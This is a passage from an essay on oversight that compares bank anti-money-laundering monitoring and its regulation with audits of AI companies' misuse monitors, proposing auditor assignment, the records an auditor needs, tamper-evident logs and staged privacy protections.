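The new guidance excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". This leaves banks with the least specific advice about the tools that change fastest, including any language model that reviews their alerts, though detailed rules would be unwise for technology that may look different in a year. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's reading of the new text, the OCC says such tools remain subject to a bank's general risk management. The regulators also plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. For now, an AI company that wants a template for validating its detectors, most of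 which are language models, will find more help in the withdrawn 2011 guidance.

### Judging banks by results

In the same month, FinCEN proposed a larger change to how regulators judge a bank's whole programme. The proposal separates designing a programme from carrying it out. Once a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out, and would have to consult FinCEN first. Examiners and auditors could not substitute their own judgement for a reasonable decision by the bank.

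These changes were not yet in force in late October 2026. The OCC and two other regulators had proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve did the same in July. Morrison Foerster's review of 26 October described the Federal Reserve's version as a proposal and reported no final rule from the others.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained when he announced the plan that Washington had asked banks to "measure success by the volume of paperwork". The figures on alerts and reports support that complaint. When examiners can criticise a bank for any missing scenario or thin case file, staff have reason to keep useless scenarios and file doubtful reports. Examiners who spend time on trivial faults can also leave themselves too little time to find serious ones.

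Serious failures often look trivial at first. TD Bank's missing paperwork on ACH transfers was a sign that most transactions were bypassing the monitoring system, even though it sounds like a technical deficiency that examiners should overlook. Under the Federal Reserve's version, regulators would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. TD Bank's failure plainly qualified, but someone had to find it before regulators could know that.

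It's also unclear which failures would count as design failures. U.S. Bank's caps were part of the system's setup, but they were also a daily choice to ignore alerts. A regulator that calls this a design failure can act freely, while one that calls it poor implementation must first establish that the failure was among the most serious.

A regulator can judge results only if somebody measures them. Redhead recommended in 2021 that police and financial intelligence agencies develop measures of how useful banks' reports are and share the findings with banks, and that regulators use those data in their examinations. A standard based on effectiveness could be better than the old one if regulators had this information, but otherwise they would check the process less and still know little about the results.

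### Does the bank system reduce crime?

The system is more than fifty years old, and nobody knows how much crime it prevents. The most quoted figures are about money laundering in general, and they are less reliable than they appear.

One estimate is that criminals launder between 2% and 5% of the world's economic output each year, or $800 billion to $2 trillion. Redhead traces it to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), but the percentages are older. Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, offered them in a 1998 speech as a probable "consensus range", not as the result of a calculation. The dollar amounts are out of date. They are 2% and 5% of $40 trillion, which was about the size of the world economy in 2003. By 2020 it was worth about $85 trillion, so the same percentages would give $1.7 trillion to $4.3 trillion.

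UNODC estimated in a 2011 report that authorities recover less than 1% of criminal proceeds, probably around 0.2%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs banks and other businesses more than a hundred times what authorities recover. These percentages come from dividing a poorly recorded amount of seized money by a guess about the total.

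Bank checks can also hurt criminals by making laundering more expensive. If a gang has $1 million to launder and authorities seize 0.2% of such money on average, the gang expects to lose $2,000. If the checks force it to pay a professional launderer 10% instead of 5%, it loses another $50,000. Counting only seizures could therefore greatly understate the effect of the checks. But there is little good evidence on how much they raise launderers' prices, or on whether higher prices reduce crime. Most countries adopted similar rules under pressure from FATF, so researchers have few countries without such rules for comparison.

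Most investigators may use the database of bank reports even though most reports in it never help anyone. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of them had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But Redhead found that fewer than 10% of reports were immediately useful. The reports have real value, but the police might get nearly as much from far fewer of them.

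Costs are similarly uncertain. A widely quoted global figure of $206 billion a year comes from a survey for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools. The Government Accountability Office looked at 11 US banks directly and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act accounted for 0.4% to 2.4% of their operating expenses in 2018. Neither estimate includes the costs to customers.

Some of those customers have done nothing wrong. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) found that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had difficulties with their banks, mostly delayed transfers, higher fees and extra demands for paperwork. About 6% had lost accounts. Banks have often refused to explain such closures, and secrecy about SARs gave them a convenient reason. In September 2026 US regulators clarified that a bank may tell a customer that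 a closure relates to suspected fraud and discuss the underlying transactions, as long as it doesn't reveal whether a SAR exists. The law had not changed, so banks had been more secretive than it required.

AI misuse monitors may be more likely than bank monitors to be worthwhile, since they can often prevent harm instead of recording it. But an AI company could repeat the banks' worst mistake, which was to spend decades on a system without collecting the data that would show whether it worked.

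### The United States gets its grades

FATF sends assessors to inspect countries too, judging each member's laws and how well they work in practice. FATF (2026) published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December, based on conditions during a visit in March.

The assessors rated US effectiveness as high or substantial on nine of eleven outcomes, and found the country compliant or largely compliant with 30 of FATF's 40 recommendations. They listed bank supervision among its strengths. According to the passages quoted by Pycraft (2026) in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, the country got the lowest rating on the other two outcomes. One is the supervision of professions outside finance, such as lawyers, accountants and estate agents, who mostly have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties. The other is information about who really owns companies.

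The ownership rating is the same as in the previous full evaluation. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) warned of "serious gaps" in access to information about who owns companies. Congress then required most companies to report their owners, and FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on the relevant recommendation from non-compliant to largely compliant. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, and the new report lowers the rating on that recommendation to partially compliant. The original rule would have covered 32 million companies. The assessors expect about 11,667 foreign companies a year to report under the narrower rule.

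This matters for monitoring because a bank that doesn't know who a customer is can't easily judge whether a payment suits them. The United States now has three years to complete a list of required actions, and must report its progress to FATF.

The Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the US system, while *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) described the country as falling short, based on the same report. The report's ratings cover very different things, so both readings have some support.

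The good ratings still warrant some caution. FATF's assessors judge whether institutions do what an effective system would do, not how much laundering gets through. They visited 17 months after TD Bank pleaded guilty, a case that could count as a success for supervision because the authorities caught the bank, or as a failure because they took so long. The visit also ended three weeks before the regulators replaced the guidance on models, so the ratings don't reflect the effects of that change.

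Good rules on paper are a poor guide to performance. According to ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025), Belgium complied fully or largely with 33 of FATF's 40 recommendations, more than the United States, but FATF rated it only moderate on nine of the eleven outcomes.

### What the law requires of AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of a bank examiner who routinely inspects the misuse monitor. The main laws rely on promises that the companies publish, and apply only to the most severe risks.

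California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also describe how they use outside parties to check their safeguards. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a company could miss romance scams for years without breaking the law, as long as its framework promised nothing about them. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official has a routine right to inspect the monitor. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law does protect employees who report serious dangers, which matters because much of the evidence against TD Bank and U.S. Bank came from employees'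 notes and messages.

The European Union goes further. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It lists monitoring and filtering of a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, and it generally calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models. Under the Act itself, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model and appoint independent experts. These powers are a good basis for checking safeguards in the model, but it is not yet clear whether the Commission will also use them to examine alert queues, staffing and missed cases.

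Three major proposals were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to bank examination because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Such approval would do little to keep a misuse monitor working, because a monitor that works at launch may fail six months later.

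### Choosing the auditor

Until governments appoint inspectors, AI companies will probably hire their own auditors, who have a reason to please them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest. It covered nearly 500 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

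The researchers tried a new system on a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and their plants cut pollution.

Factory smoke is easier to measure than the misuse a monitor misses. There are also far fewer AI companies than factories in Gujarat, so an auditor would know that it might be assigned the same company again. The main idea should still apply to AI companies. They could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or an independent body could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat part of each audit.

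### The records an auditor needs

The bank cases suggest which records to ask for, because investigators reconstructed both failures from documents that ordinary checks had overlooked or never requested.

| Record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| A product list drawn from billing records, with total traffic and the traffic each detector received | Whether any product bypasses the monitor |
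| Every version of each detector, threshold and policy, with its dates and approver | Who weakened a detector, and why |
| All alerts, including those that expired or fell below a cap | Whether staffing determines how much the company finds |
| All test results, including those of tests that staff later stopped | Whether the company stopped measuring after bad news |
| Proposals for new detectors, with the reason for each rejection | Whether known gaps stayed open to save money |
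| Requests for staff, with the replies | Whether managers knew about a shortage |
| Reviewers' decisions, and the name of anyone who overruled them | Whether people outside the safety team intervened |
| Outside tips, with the date of the monitor's first flag on each account | How much misuse the monitor misses |

The auditor should also interview staff without their managers present. An auditor might have learned more from talking to one of the TD Bank employees who had proposed monitoring ACH transfers than from several annual assessments.

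A company could alter its records before an audit. The auditor could detect this if the company sent it a digital fingerprint of that day's log each night. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole log, and it reveals nothing about the contents. If anybody later changes even one entry, the log will no longer match its code. A company could still leave something out on the day itself, so the auditor also has to compare the log with billing records.

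### Protecting users during an audit

An audit could become another invasion of privacy if outsiders read thousands of people's conversations. Most of the work doesn't require this. An auditor can do it in stages, moving to more sensitive material only when the earlier stages leave a question open:

1. Examine counts, scores, dates and decisions, with no conversation text. This would have been enough to find TD Bank's missing transactions and U.S. Bank's caps.
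2. Send planted cases from the auditor's own accounts, which exposes no real user.
3. Read a small random sample of real conversations on the company's computers, with names and contact details removed and copying disabled.
4. Ask for a user's identity only if the audit can't answer a specific question without it, and record the reason.

The third stage can be small for common kinds of misuse. In the first detector example, 800 of 10,000 daily alerts were real. If reviewers wrongly closed half of those, about 4% of the 9,600 closed alerts would be misuse. A random sample of 100, about 1% of the closed alerts, would contain about four such cases, and would contain none less than 2% of the time. The auditor must choose the sample, since a company that chose it could leave out its mistakes. For rare harms, planted cases are the better test.

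Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families. Auditors therefore need a duty of confidentiality, with penalties for breaking it, and should not pass what they read to the police unless someone's life is in danger. Using government inspectors is harder in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment limits official searches. A law could let them carry out the first two stages routinely and require a legal process before they read users' conversations.

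Keeping records for auditors also conflicts with deleting them for privacy. FinCEN faces this choice with the roughly 15 million ownership reports it collected before it exempted domestic companies. It plans to delete the information on US persons, citing privacy, information security and public trust. Deleting the information would protect those people from a leak, but it would also prevent investigators from using it. An AI company can avoid some of this conflict by keeping different records for different periods. It could keep the text of most unflagged conversations for only a few months, which still leaves time for a look-back. It could keep the scores, detector versions and decisions for several years.
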